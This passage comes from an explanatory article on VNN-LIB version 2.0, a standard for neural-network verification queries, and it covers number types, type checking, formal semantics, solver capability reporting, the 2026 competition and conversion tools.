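(assert (!= Y[0] X[0]))
```

"relu_out" is the network file's name for the output of the three ReLU units. No real numbers satisfy this query, so the property holds over the reals. Replacing `real` with `float32` throughout changes the property being checked. The new property fails for the input (0.5, −16,777,216), where the first unit is on and y is 0.

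Roy and colleagues describe the `real` type as explicit permission for a solver to ignore rounding. They didn't want to exclude the many solvers that do this, but they wanted whoever writes the query to authorise it. A file can't mix types in one comparison, even where a conversion would be safe.

A type checker also rejects an index outside the declared shape, a network whose inputs have a different shape, and a comparison such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)` that contains no variable. A property with swapped speeds, contradictory bounds or a missing negation is well-formed, so the type checker can't detect these errors and the audit is still necessary.

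The formal semantics defines a query as the question of whether some input to the given networks makes every assertion true. This definition depends on what the networks compute, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its number types, the function each network computes and the meaning of its comparisons. They call this list a network theory. A new ONNX release then needs a new network theory but no new version of VNN-LIB. However, the definition of a `float32` query will remain incomplete until someone defines ONNX precisely. A working group began writing a precise definition of part of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026.

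The whole standard has been formalised in Agda, a proof assistant that checks that the definitions fit together. The formalisation does not show whether any particular solver follows those definitions, but it gives developers a precise statement to prove their solvers correct against.

The grammar also permits products of variables, so the restriction to linear constraints now comes from the solvers rather than the language.

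### Which solvers support it

A solver doesn't have to support all of VNN-LIB version 2.0. The standard defines a command for reporting a solver's capabilities, so a developer can adopt the new format without supporting nonlinear arithmetic, hidden layers or multiple networks. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) offered to help developers convert their solvers and planned to send a team of students to do so.

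In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track came with a version 2.0 file. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something unfamiliar. α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark, including those available only in version 2.0, so it presumably reads at least the parts of version 2.0 that those benchmarks use. Agate, a new, unfinished tool, accepts version 2.0 queries and merges each query and its network into a single model. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

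The best place to find a solver for a specific query is the *VNN-LIB Solver Database*, which installs each registered solver and records the features it reports supporting. Users can search it by the features they need, such as polynomial arithmetic together with convolution layers. Older solvers remain usable for simpler properties, because the package *VNN-LIB Python* can convert a version 2.0 query into the format of earlier competitions. The converted file is new text, so it is worth rerunning the known good and bad cases on it.
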